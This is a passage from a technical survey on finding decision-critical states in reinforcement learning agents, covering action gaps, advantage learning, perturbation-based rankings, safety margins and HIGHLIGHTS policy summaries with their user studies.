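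Spielberg and Azaria used criticality to decide how far ahead a learning algorithm should look. Many algorithms update their estimate for a state from the rewards over the next few steps plus the estimate for the state reached after that. The designer has to fix the number of steps. Looking far ahead is safe if the agent has no real choices along the way. If it has real choices, it may choose differently next time, and the rewards it collected are then a poor basis for the estimate. Their algorithm adds up the criticality of the states ahead and stops once the total reaches 1, so it looks further ahead when the choice of action matters less.

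In a branching road network where junctions had a criticality of 1 and all other stretches had 0, the algorithm found the best route after about 1,000 attempts, while ordinary Q-learning took about 6,000. The researchers set these criticalities by hand and built the network to show the method's benefits. The experiment is therefore evidence that knowing which states are critical helps, but it does not test a way of finding them.

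### Why an inaccurate critic can make good decisions

Farahmand became interested in the action gap because practitioners had often noticed that agents performed almost perfectly even when their value estimates were still far from correct. This happens because an agent only needs to rank its actions correctly. In B, braking is worth 12 more than either alternative, so the critic could be wrong by almost 6 about every action and the driver would still brake. On the empty road, an error of just over 0.05 in each estimate could make the second-best action look best, but that action is worth only 0.1 less than the best one.

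The proof makes this precise for agents with two actions. Let ε be the largest error in any action value. The agent can choose wrongly only in states where the gap is at most 2ε, and there the wrong choice costs at most 2ε. Now suppose that small gaps are rare, in the sense that for any number t, the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ for some constants c and ζ. States where the gap is exactly zero do not count, because either action is fine. Then the average loss from a single decision is at most

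2ε × c(2ε)^ζ = c(2ε)^(1+ζ)

The full theorem multiplies this by another constant that accounts for how losses build up over a run and how often the agent's mistakes lead it into states where it makes more mistakes. If nothing is known about the gaps, ζ is 0, and the bound on the loss shrinks only in proportion to the error. If ζ is 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

Farahmand illustrates the effect with an agent that moves along a chain of 500 states. During training, the performance loss shrank roughly in proportion to the error raised to the power 1.85, so halving the error cut the loss by a factor of about 3.6.

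An inaccurate critic can still be useful for finding critical states. If each of its estimates is off by at most 1, the estimated Q-range of B will be between 10 and 14, which is clearly large. The estimated Q-range of A could be between 0 and 2.2, so the order of states near the bottom of the list means very little. These errors matter less to someone who looks only at the top of the list, provided that the critic's errors about actions the agent rarely tries are not much larger than its other errors.

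### Training methods that widen the gap

Because large gaps protect an agent from its critic's errors, researchers have designed training methods that make the gaps larger. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) studied several, including a version of advantage learning, an older method. They focused on tasks such as video games, in which an agent acts many times a second and each action has little effect. The average gap in such a game can be tiny compared with the values, as Wang and colleagues found in Seaquest.

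Ordinary Q-learning repeatedly replaces each action value with a target, which is the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Advantage learning subtracts a fraction α of the current difference between the best action and the action in question:

new Q(s,a) = target − α[V(s) − Q(s,a)]

Here V(s) is the highest current action value in the state, and 0 ≤ α < 1. The bracket is zero for the action that currently looks best, so nothing changes for that action, while every other action loses some value at each update.

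The long-run effect follows in a few lines. Write Q\* and V\* for the correct values under the best possible policy. Bellemare and colleagues proved that V(s) still converges to V\*(s), which means that the target for each action converges to Q\*(s,a). Once the values have settled,

Q(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − α[V\*(s) − Q(s,a)]

Subtracting both sides from V\*(s) gives

V\*(s) − Q(s,a) = [V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)] + α[V\*(s) − Q(s,a)]

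and collecting the terms gives

V\*(s) − Q(s,a) = [V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)] / (1 − α)

So advantage learning divides every difference from the best action by 1 − α. A difference of zero stays zero, which leaves the best action and its value as they were. Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, credit the exact factor to earlier work by Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya, and give 0.9 as the recommended value of α. At that setting, every difference becomes ten times as large:

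| State | Action values, ordinary training | Q-range | Action values, advantage learning with α = 0.9 | Q-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: success nearly assured | 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 | 0.2 | 9, 8, 7 | 2 |
| B: one right action | 6, −6, −6 | 12 | 6, −114, −114 | 120 |

Both agents drive identically, but a rule that treats every state with a Q-range above 1 as critical would select B but not A for the first agent, and both for the second. A threshold that works for one agent can therefore fail for another that behaves the same way, because their developers used different training methods. The value of −114 is also no longer an estimate of expected return, because no action in B leads to an expected return that low.

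Advantage learning preserves the ranking of states because it scales every difference by the same factor. Related methods may change the ranking. Bellemare and colleagues' consistent Bellman operator applies the correction only to the extent that an action may leave the agent in the same state, so by the same algebra it divides the difference by 1 − γp, where p is the probability of staying in that state. If the wrong action in a state lowers the expected return by 2 and leaves the agent there nine times in ten, then with γ at 0.99 the difference grows from 2 to about 18. This exceeds the difference of 12 in B, if the wrong actions in B always lead to another state. In the broader family of methods that Bellemare and colleagues studied, the values of the worse actions may never converge, even though the best action remains correct.

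Widening the gap between action values can also improve an agent's performance. When Bellemare and colleagues trained agents on 60 Atari games, advantage learning scored significantly higher than the standard method on 37 and significantly lower on one. Zhang and colleagues later showed that widening the gap has a drawback. Early in training, the agent is often wrong about which action is best, and advantage learning then lowers the estimated value of the action that is actually best.

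In a chain of 11 states with a small reward nearby and a larger one at the far end, ordinary updates took 78 rounds to find the best policy and ended with an average gap between action values of 1.65. Advantage learning took 138 rounds and ended with an average gap of 163.33. Zhang and colleagues' method, which widens a gap only when the two values are already close, took 113 rounds and ended with an average gap of 15.71. Because this method treats large and small gaps differently, its scores can't be converted back using a single factor.

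### Absurd actions and the scale of rewards

Amir and Amir, who use the Q-range in HIGHLIGHTS to pick clips for their summaries, acknowledge that it may make little sense when there are many possible actions, because the agent will never consider the worst one. They suggest variance or regret as possible replacements. Some replacements help more than others. The example shows this if every state gains a fourth action, steering into the barrier, with a value of −10.

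| Score | A before | A with barrier | B before | B with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-range | 0.2 | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Best minus mean | 0.1 | 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| Variance, equal weights | 0.007 | 67 | 32 | 36 |
| Action gap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12 | 12 |

Q-range and variance now rank the empty road as more critical than the emergency, because the driver there has more to lose. Best minus mean still ranks B first, but by a much smaller margin. The action gap does not change.

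The equal-weight variance also depends on how the designer divides up the actions. If the car has 99 slightly different ways to drive safely along the empty road, all worth about 9, and one way to hit the barrier, the variance falls from 67 to about 3.6, even though the road and the danger are unchanged. The Q-range stays at 19.

Having many actions can inflate the Q-range even when none of them is absurd, because it becomes more likely that the critic's estimate is far too high for one action and far too low for another. If all the actions in a state are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated Q-range will average about 1.7 with three actions and 3.6 with eighteen, the number in Seaquest.

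The size of the rewards affects the scores too. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the Q-range, the best-minus-mean score and the action gap by 10, and the variance by 100. In Torrey and Taylor's version of Pac-Man, a food pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost 200, and the Q-range in a typical game reached several hundred. In Spielberg and Azaria's shooting game, where a hit earns 1 and a miss loses 1, the Q-range cannot exceed 2. Even within Pac-Man, the best threshold for giving advice varied from 20 to 250, depending on the learning algorithms and on how the teacher and student represented the game.

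Karino and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by taking the top 10% of states, whatever their scores. In Breakout and Walker2d, they found that shares from 5% to 50% gave similar results. A percentage is a sensible choice within one agent, and it also works after advantage learning. But it always labels some states critical, even in a task that has no critical states. The researchers report that their exploration method neither helps nor does significant harm in such tasks. A person shown the top 10% as "critical states" might be worse off, because the selection would not reveal that these decisions hardly matter.

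Rescaling does not remove the designer's judgment from the scores either. If the designer doubles the penalty for a collision and leaves the other rewards alone, states with a risk of collision move up the list. The viewer may want this, but only if the penalty reflects how bad a collision is. Adding potential-based shaping rewards, by contrast, leaves the scores unchanged.

### What the agent does next

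An action's value also depends on how the agent acts afterwards. Karino and colleagues assume that the agent keeps following its current policy, while Huang and colleagues write their formula as though it will always choose the best action later. Both assumptions give the same values for an agent that already acts optimally, but they can give very different values for one that does not. Suppose that changing lanes in B puts the car on a gravel shoulder. An expert could recover, making the action worth 5, but this driver would lose control, making it worth −6. The action gap in B is therefore 1 if we assume expert driving afterwards and 12 if we assume her own.

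Someone deciding whether to rely on this particular driver needs the second figure, because the same driver will be at the wheel after the mistake. The first figure is more informative about the road, since it shows the loss a mistake causes even if everything afterwards goes well. A published score may rest on either assumption, and the formula for the Q-range or the variance looks the same in both cases.

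Under both assumptions, the agent makes one unusual choice and then returns to its usual behavior. Bellemare and colleagues show how misleading this can be with an agent that repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake. Eating it brings an immediate reward but carries a one-in-two chance of ending up permanently in a bad state. If eating cake once and abstaining ever after lowers the expected return by ε, eating it at every opportunity lowers the return by ε/(1 − γ/2), or almost 2ε when γ is 0.99. The action value accounts for eating cake only once, so it understates the loss from eating it repeatedly.

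The problem is worse for agents that act often. Atari agents typically choose an action about 15 times a second. If the driver in B chose that often, holding her speed for one fifteenth of a second before braking might make almost no difference, although holding it for a full second would cause the collision. Every action gap could then be small until it was too late to brake, and a one-step score would miss the moments when she could still have avoided the collision. Those moments could be detected only by measuring the effect of keeping to the wrong action for several steps.

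## Testing importance by changing what the agent does

Most one-step scores depend on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. They also depend on a single different action, which the agent can often undo at its next step. Researchers can avoid both problems by making the agent act differently, for one step or for many, and measuring how its results change.

Suppose the driver behind the braking car makes four decisions, a fraction of a second apart, before a collision becomes unavoidable. She has three actions each time. Only braking prevents the collision, but it works at any of the four decisions, and her policy is to brake as soon as she can. If she holds her speed once and then follows her policy, she brakes at the second decision and her return is still 6. Every action at the first decision therefore has a value of 6, and the Q-range is zero. But if she holds her speed all four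 times, she crashes and her return is −6.

### Small time steps

The more often an agent decides, the less any one decision can change. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved this for environments in which the state changes smoothly. Let δ be the time between decisions. An action that lasts for time δ earns a reward proportional to δ and moves the agent a distance proportional to δ. If nearby states have similar values, the value of the next state differs from the current one by an amount that is also proportional to δ. So for small δ,

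Q(s,a) ≈ V(s) + δ × (a term that depends on the action)

The state value hardly changes with δ, but the advantage shrinks towards zero.

Suppose an agent loses 6 points for every second it drifts out of its lane. One wrong decision then loses 0.6 points if the agent makes 10 decisions a second, and 0.12 if it makes 50. A rule that treats any Q-range above 0.5 as critical would select this state at 10 decisions a second but not at 50, even though the road and the driving are the same.

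Tallec and colleagues credit Baird (1994) with an informal version of the argument and with the remedy of dividing the advantage by δ. This gives a loss per second, which is 6 in the example at either frame rate. Dividing after training doesn't help if the critic's errors are already larger than the differences between actions, so Tallec and colleagues train the network to estimate the rescaled advantage directly.

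The proof does not cover actions with abrupt consequences. In Spielberg and Azaria's shooting game, firing the only bullet settles the result no matter how short the time step is. At a high frame rate, a one-step score may therefore rank such a decision far above gradual ones like steering, even if steering badly for a whole second would do just as much harm.

### Random actions and safety margins

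Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure deviations that last for several steps. They define the true criticality of a moment as

expected return under the agent's policy − expected return if the next n actions are random

After the n random actions, the agent goes back to its policy. For n = 1 and an agent that always takes its best action, the criticality is the best-minus-mean score, measured in a simulator instead of read from the critic. In the example with four chances to brake, the criticality is zero for n = 1, 2 and 3. With n = 4, the driver has about a 20% chance, (2/3)⁴, of never picking the brake, so the criticality is about 2.4.

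To measure it, the researchers save the simulator at the chosen moment and let the agent play on for 459 steps, after which rewards count for less than 1% of their original weight. They then return to the saved moment and repeat the run with random actions. They do this at least ten times, stopping once they are 95% confident that the average loss is within 0.2 of the true figure.

This is far too slow for monitoring an agent while it runs. The researchers therefore used a one-step score that is quick to compute to predict the true criticality. For one type of agent, the score is the Q-range. For the other, it is the difference between the log probabilities of the most and least likely actions. They recorded the score and the true criticality at 1,000 moments for each agent, with every moment taken from a different game. They chose half of the moments at random and the other half to cover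 high and low scores evenly. For each score and each n, they estimated a loss that 95% of moments would not exceed.

This gives a safety margin, the largest number of random actions the agent can take before that loss exceeds what the user will accept. A margin of 4, for example, means that four random actions in a row are very unlikely to cause a loss larger than the user will accept. Collecting the data for four agents, two in each of two Atari games, took about a week on one desktop computer. Finding a margin then only requires looking up the current score in a table.

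The one-step scores were rough guides. One agent won at Pong by 20 or 21 points out of a possible 21, yet its scores seemed to understate the importance of a range of situations. A poor score mainly makes the margins too cautious, because the 95% level has to allow for moments that look safe but are not. The limits held in 93% to 100% of cases when the researchers tested them on held-out moments.

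Grushin and colleagues also checked whether the margins shrank before an agent lost a ship in Beamrider, a game in which the player's ship shoots at enemies. For an accepted loss of 1, one agent's margin averaged 9.2 random actions over whole games and 2.5 one step before it lost a ship. The other agent's margin fell from 4.7 to 2.0. Just before an agent lost a ship, the one-step score was among the top 5% of all scores in 47% of cases for the first agent and 22% for the second. They suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the first agent's losses. The scores clearly predict losses better than chance, but nobody intervened in these games, and a warning one step ahead probably comes too late for a person to act on.

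The definition also relies on the agent's own action being a good one. The bad driver always changes lanes in B and gets −6, while a random action there would get her −2 on average. The criticality of B for her is therefore −6 − (−2) = −4, lower than that of the empty road. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent about to lose its ship has usually chosen badly and so has little to lose from acting at random. The one-step score can still be high at such moments, because the agent has learned from similar situations that the choice matters. The warnings in Beamrider therefore depended on the agent's own estimates, which the simulated deviations were meant to check.

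### Replacing decisions with a default action

In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues replace the agent's decisions with a simple default, usually repeating the previous action. They rank the decisions with fault localization, a technique for finding bugs in software. A programmer runs a program on many tests, records which lines of code ran in each test, and suspects the lines that ran mostly in failed tests. Pouget and colleagues apply the same statistics to an agent's states.

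The researchers let the agent play hundreds or thousands of games. Each time it reaches a new state, they decide at random, usually with a 20% probability, whether to make it take the default action whenever it is in that state for the rest of the game. A game counts as a success if the score passes a threshold. A state ranks high if games tended to fail when the default replaced the agent's decision there and succeed when the agent chose its own action. The method needs no access to the critic and took about half an hour for most games. Since Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, the researchers first shrink each one to 18 by 14 gray pixels and treat matching images as the same state.

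The ranking is tested with a "pruned" agent, which makes its own decisions only in the top-ranked states and takes the default action everywhere else. The test measures how many states the pruned agent must decide for itself to recover 90% of the original agent's score. The table compares the ranking with a random one.

| Game | States kept | Steps where the agent decides | Steps with a random ranking |
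|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 31% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 99% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 97% | 92% |

In CartPole, most of the agent's decisions were unnecessary. In Space Invaders, the agent needed to decide in only 30% of the states, but it spent 93% of its time in them. The pruned agent reached the 90% mark in 17 of 23 Atari games, and in 13 of those 17 it still decided for itself in more than 80% of steps. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers reported the best result from four formulas at each point. In the other six games, the pruned agent kept meeting states that had not come up during the ranking, where it took the default action. In Boxing, these made up 75% of the states it visited.

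In CartPole, the researchers compared a fully trained agent, which scored 200, with one whose training they had stopped early, which scored 97. The two agreed on about 64% of actions overall but on 80% in the most important tenth of states. The weaker agent seemed to have learned the most important decisions first, so a summary of those states would have hidden much of the difference between the agents. This is a single comparison in a very simple task.

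McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, measured a decision's importance more directly, as the average loss when a random action replaces it. In twenty grid worlds where the agent had to avoid lava, their ranking did about as well as fault localization. They prefer theirs because it is easier to interpret as a causal effect.

### Learning which steps to randomize

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, called a mask, to decide at every step whether the original agent acts or a random action replaces its choice. Training rewards the mask for randomizing as many steps as possible while keeping the agent's total reward close to its original level. A state's importance is the probability that the mask leaves the agent in control. The method needs only the agent's observations and actions, but training the mask is a separate reinforcement learning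 problem and usually requires a simulator. Once trained, the mask scores each new state immediately.

In ten games, the masked agents' rewards differed from the originals' by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most. The researchers then let an attacker disrupt the agent at 10% of its steps and compared four ways of choosing those steps. One chose the states with the most extreme values, whether good or bad. Another used the best-minus-mean score. A third, EDGE, fits a statistical model to recorded games to estimate how each step affected the final reward. The table shows how far the agent's win rate fell, in percentage points.

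| Steps chosen by | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Connect 4 | DouDizhu | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme state value | 0.4 | 14.8 | 26.3 | 18.6 | 77.3 |
| Best minus mean | 36.2 | 28.9 | 22.6 | 25.2 | 72.0 |
| EDGE | 63.0 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 0.3 | 70.0 |
| StateMask | 84.9 | 35.9 | 35.4 | 29.9 | 83.0 |

High-value and decision-critical states can be very different, as they were in Pong. Disrupting the agent in the states it valued most or least made almost no difference, probably because the point was already won or lost. In Connect 4 and StarCraft II, however, extreme values identified important states slightly better than best minus mean did. Cheng and colleagues attribute the value-based method to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but both groups scored states by comparing action values.

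StateMask also came first in a test that measured how much the reward changed when random actions replaced the agent's own at the steps each method rated most important. The test favors StateMask because its mask is trained on the effects of random actions. In a survey of 41 people, most of whom knew something about explaining agents, 71% said StateMask's choice of moments matched their intuition best for a strong agent, and 59% said so for a weaker one. This suggests that its selections look sensible, but the survey did not test what people learned from them.

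The researchers acknowledge that if the mask must preserve the total reward, it may randomize one good decision and one bad one whose effects cancel, making both look unimportant. A later version, *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), instead trains the mask to earn as much reward as possible, with a small bonus for every step it randomizes. Training took 16.8% less time on average, and the explanations were about as accurate. But the supporting proof assumes that in every state, random actions are on average no better than the agent's own policy. This is false for the driver who always changes lanes in B, so the mask would learn to randomize her decision there and B would look unimportant.

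RICE is mainly a method for improving agents that have stopped learning. It restarts training partly from the usual starting point and partly from critical states, and rewards the agent for exploring from there. In a driving simulator, this raised the agent's score from 10.3 to 17.0. Restarting from randomly chosen states instead of critical ones raised it only to 11.7. StateMask's original method, which restarted only from critical states, lowered it to 7.6. In Hopper, where a simulated leg learns to hop, critical states had almost no advantage over random ones (3,664 points against 3,649). The researchers note that practicing in a critical state teaches an agent little if it already acts perfectly there.

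*MAGIC-MASK*, a successor from 2025, extends the approach to several agents that share information about which states they have masked.

### Agents that pay to make a decision

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, build the question of which decisions matter into training. At each step, the agent can either choose an action itself or be "lazy" and leave the choice to a default policy. Choosing costs a small penalty. The agent therefore learns to take control only when

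value of its best action − average value of the default's action > penalty

where the values also take account of later penalties. The states in which it takes control are the important ones. If the default is a random action and the penalty is 1, the driver would take control in B and C, where choosing well is worth 8 and 4 more than acting at random, but not in A or D, where it is worth 0.1. With a penalty of 5, she would take control only in B.

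Even with a random default, agents trained this way came close to a standard algorithm's scores on Atari games and sometimes beat them, while taking control in a limited share of states. *Timing is Everything* (2022) describes a similar method for tasks in which every action has a real cost. Both methods explain an agent that has learned to make fewer decisions, so a developer who already has a trained agent would have to train another one, which may behave differently.

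### Measures that do not use lost reward

*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) also makes an agent take random actions and then return to its policy, but it counts how often the agent passes through the same state again on its way to the goal. If the agent nearly always has to come back, the state is important. Random actions that end the run are not allowed. The method therefore finds bottlenecks, whether or not a wrong step there does much harm, and doesn't account for dangers such as cliffs.

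*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) presents the Deep State Identifier, which needs only videos of an agent and the return from each run, not a record of its actions. One network learns to predict the return from the video. A second network gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. It is trained to keep the prediction accurate, select as few frames as possible, and leave little useful information in the rest.

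Hiding frames from a network tests the network's prediction and never changes what the agent does. A frame can be very informative about the return without being decision-critical. In the shooting game, the frame just after a well-aimed shot is enough to predict a hit, but by then the agent's actions no longer affect the result. The method is useful when researchers have recordings and no simulator, but to find where a different action would have changed the result, they still have to test different actions.

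### How often a state comes up

A highly critical state can have little effect on an agent's average results if the agent rarely visits it. McNamee and Chockler point out that if a ranking puts important but rare states at the top, an agent that makes its own decisions only in those states will act randomly most of the time.

A result usually credited to Kakade and Langford (2002), the performance difference lemma, makes the relationship exact. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π from the start of a run, and let π′ be any other policy. Then

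J(π′) − J(π) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s,a)

Here A(s,a) is the advantage under the original policy π, and d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the new policy π′, with later visits discounted. So the effect of changing a decision is its advantage multiplied by how often the new policy makes it.

The proof uses the same cancellation as reward shaping. The advantage of an action is the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and V is the value under the original policy. The discounted sum of these terms along a run of the new policy is the run's return minus V(s₀), the value of the first state, because all the other V terms cancel. Averaging over runs gives J(π′) − J(π).

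Suppose returns are undiscounted and a driver acts correctly everywhere except in states A and B, where she always makes a mistake. A is the empty road, where she makes five decisions per drive and easing off lowers her return by 0.1 each time. B is the emergency, which arises on one drive in 500.

| | B: one right action | A: success nearly assured |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from each mistake | 12 | 0.1 |
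| Visits per drive | 0.002 | 5 |
| Average loss per drive | 0.024 | 0.5 |

The agent's habit on the empty road lowers the average return about 20 times as much as its failure to brake, although state B is 120 times as critical. The two would matter equally only if emergencies arose on about one drive in 24. A developer who wants to raise the average return should therefore start with the empty road. Someone deciding whether to let the agent drive still needs to see what it does in B, particularly if the penalty for a collision understates the harm.

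The lemma also explains how a driver with four chances to brake can crash even though no single deviation seems to matter. Holding her speed has an advantage of zero at the first three decisions and −12 at the fourth. A good driver brakes at the first decision, so she never reaches the fourth without having braked. Recordings of her driving therefore do not contain the state where the whole loss occurs, which she reaches only if someone makes her deviate for several steps.

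How often an agent visits each state also affects how researchers should judge rankings. Pouget and colleagues tried ranking states by how often they came up. This seemed to work well when they counted the share of states kept, because restoring the most common states gave the agent back control of most steps. When they counted steps instead, it did much worse than fault localization.

### Which action to substitute

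The result of an intervention depends on which action replaces the agent's usual one. Suppose that in each of three states the driver can hold her speed, brake or change lanes. In A, the empty road, holding her speed is worth 9.0, changing lanes 8.9 and braking 8.8. In B only braking is safe, and in C every action except changing lanes is safe. The table shows how much one replacement reduces the value for a driver who normally takes the best action.

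| Replacement | A: success nearly assured | B: one right action | C: one wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random action | 0.1 | 8 | 4 |
| Always hold speed | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Always brake | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst action | 0.2 | 12 | 12 |

If the default is to brake, the empty road becomes the most important of the three states, because it is the only one where braking does any harm. Pouget and colleagues give a similar example from CartPole. If the default is to push the cart right, only states where the pole leans left look important, although the task is symmetrical. A default is useful when the viewer has a particular alternative in mind, for example when asking whether a car would have crashed if it had driven straight on.

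Pouget and colleagues also repeated their experiments with random actions in place of repeated ones. They found little difference in most games and concluded that the choice did not affect their findings. But the difference was large in some games. Switching from repeated to random actions raised the share of steps in which the pruned agent had to choose its own action from 42% to 96% in Pong, and lowered it from 97% to 71% in Phoenix.

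Real mistakes often follow a pattern, as when a driver keeps failing to notice the car ahead, and random actions don't reproduce it. Over several steps, random actions can also cancel out or include the right action by luck. In the example with four chances to brake, four random actions lose 2.4 on average, while holding speed four times loses 12. More random actions don't always do more harm. For one of Grushin and colleagues' Pong agents, the estimated limit on the loss was almost always lower after 32 random actions than after 16. The agent sometimes lost a second point after it had regained control, and in some cases this was more likely after the shorter disturbance.

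Substituting the worst action gives the most cautious result, but it requires knowing which action is worst, and the agent's critic may be wrong about this. In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) chose random actions over an adversary based on the agent's own policy because such an adversary may miss the failings they wanted to measure.

None of these replacements is good at finding the states where an agent already acts badly, because that requires a replacement better than the agent's own choice. For the driver who always changes lanes in B, replacing her action with the worst one would change nothing, while replacing it with braking would raise her return by 12. *TwinCheck* (2026) reports an example with agents that use software tools. A checking system replaced 71 of 3,665 actions, all in runs that had originally failed, and 37 of those runs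 then succeeded.

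## From importance scores to summaries people can watch

A score can pick out a state, but people can rarely learn much from a single frame. One frame of a car behind another car's brake lights doesn't show how fast either is going or whether the driver reacts in time. A useful summary needs clips, and its designer has to decide how long each should last and how to avoid repetition. Much of the later work builds on HIGHLIGHTS, the method Amir and Amir published in 2018, or uses it for comparison.

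### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator, calculates the Q-range of each state the agent reaches, and keeps a list of the k most important states so far. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the one with the lowest Q-range only if its own Q-range is higher. Each state on the list comes with a clip of the states around it. In the five-clip summaries that Amir and Amir tested, each clip contained the 29 states before the important one and the 10 after it, so viewers mostly saw the approach to a decision.

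After adding a state, the algorithm skips the next 50 so that clips don't overlap. This can make it miss the most important moment, because it selects states while the game is still running. Suppose the lowest Q-range on the list is 7, and a car approaches an emergency. The Q-range is 8 at first, and fifteen steps later it is 12. The algorithm adds the first state and skips the second, and the clip ends five steps before the most important decision. Recording the games first and sorting the states afterward avoids the problem, but takes more time and memory.

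The states with the largest Q-ranges may also all be versions of the same emergency. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state only with the most similar state already on the list, and replaces that state if the new one has a larger Q-range. Suppose the list contains a braking emergency with a Q-range of 12 and an overtaking truck with a Q-range of 9, and the car then meets a second braking emergency with a Q-range of 11. The basic algorithm would drop the truck. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two emergencies, rejects the new one and keeps the truck. The designer must supply a measure of how similar two states are.

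### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested both versions on three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. The clips did not show the score. For comparison, participants also judged the agents from the first five clips of play and from five random clips.

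| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Odds ratio for choosing the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 12.09 |
| 1 | 40 | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2.38 |
| 2 | 48 | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 3.06 |
| 2 | 48 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 5.15 |

An odds ratio multiplies the odds of a correct choice. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, a ratio of 2.38 would raise that to about 78%, and a ratio of 5.15 to about 89%.

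The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent seemed to take more risks early in the game, and some participants expected it to die sooner. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS significantly outperformed random clips only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. The two weakest agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the best and worst were easy to tell apart even from random clips. The diversity variant significantly outperformed the basic version only for the two weakest agents. Participants choosing between those two often cited a clip in which the worse agent got caught by a ghost. Amir and Amir worry that people may give too much weight to single events like this, and suggest telling viewers how often each situation arises.

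People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS made participants more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made them more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did when they compared the best and worst agents, although they were not significantly more accurate. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

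Neither experiment compared Q-range clips with clips of high-value or low-value states. The results show that Q-range clips were better than unselected footage, but another rule that skipped the dull parts might have done just as well. In this game, the important states probably overlap a great deal with states of very high or very low value. The important states typically had Pac-Man close to a ghost or about to eat a power pill, which makes ghosts edible for a while. An agent can expect many points when edible ghosts are nearby and may expect few when a ghost is closing in.

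### Summaries of neural-network agents

The agents in these experiments based their action values on seven hand-designed features and had at most four moves. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, applied the diversity variant to neural networks that played the Atari version of Pac-Man from the screen. They first had to change the importance score from the Q-range to the action gap. The Atari game accepts nine commands, some of which do the same thing, and two of the three agents largely neglected certain commands. The critic's estimates for those commands could be arbitrarily low, which made the Q-range uninformative.

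Duplicate commands also make the action gap unreliable. Suppose Pac-Man can escape a ghost only by moving left, and "left" and "up-left" both move him left. An accurate critic gives both commands the same value, so the action gap is zero even though his life depends on the choice. The gap is large only if the critic undervalues one of the duplicates. So some of the selected states may have had large gaps because the agent had neglected a command rather than because much was at stake.

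The clips still helped people. The researchers trained one agent on the normal score, one on rewards for power pills only, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. They divided 133 participants into four groups, who saw either action-gap clips or random clips, with or without saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that contributed most to the network's decision. Participants first described each agent's strategy and picked the objects that mattered most to it, then chose the better player from each pair of agents.

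| | Random clips | Action-gap clips | Random clips with saliency maps | Action-gap clips with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking the right objects | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices of the better player | 54% | 70% | 65% | 71% |

The choice of clips made a significant difference in every comparison except when participants with saliency maps picked the better player. The maps made no significant difference. Most participants didn't mention them when explaining their answers, and some found them hard to follow in a moving video. There was weak evidence (p = 0.088) that the maps helped participants who saw action-gap clips describe the agents' strategies more accurately, mainly because these participants noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man.

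A follow-up found that the benefit of selecting clips depends on the task. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or keeping to the right lane. The agents learned a separate action value for each type of reward, and some participants saw these values as a bar chart beside each selected state. The charts significantly improved accuracy in Pac-Man (159 participants) and in a highway simulator (127 participants). Without charts, HIGHLIGHTS clips were significantly better than randomly sampled ones in Pac-Man but not in the highway simulator, where the researchers suspect that the agents had too few ways to behave differently.

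Charts showing what made up the agent's values helped people identify its preferences more than choosing better states did. The two approaches may complement each other when an agent's preferences are close. For example, one highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People identified its preference 55% of the time with charts and HIGHLIGHTS states, 44% with charts and random states, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone and 18% with random clips alone, although the groups were small. The charts improved accuracy without substantially raising confidence or satisfaction, so asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor way to evaluate it.

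### Value extremes in the Frogger study

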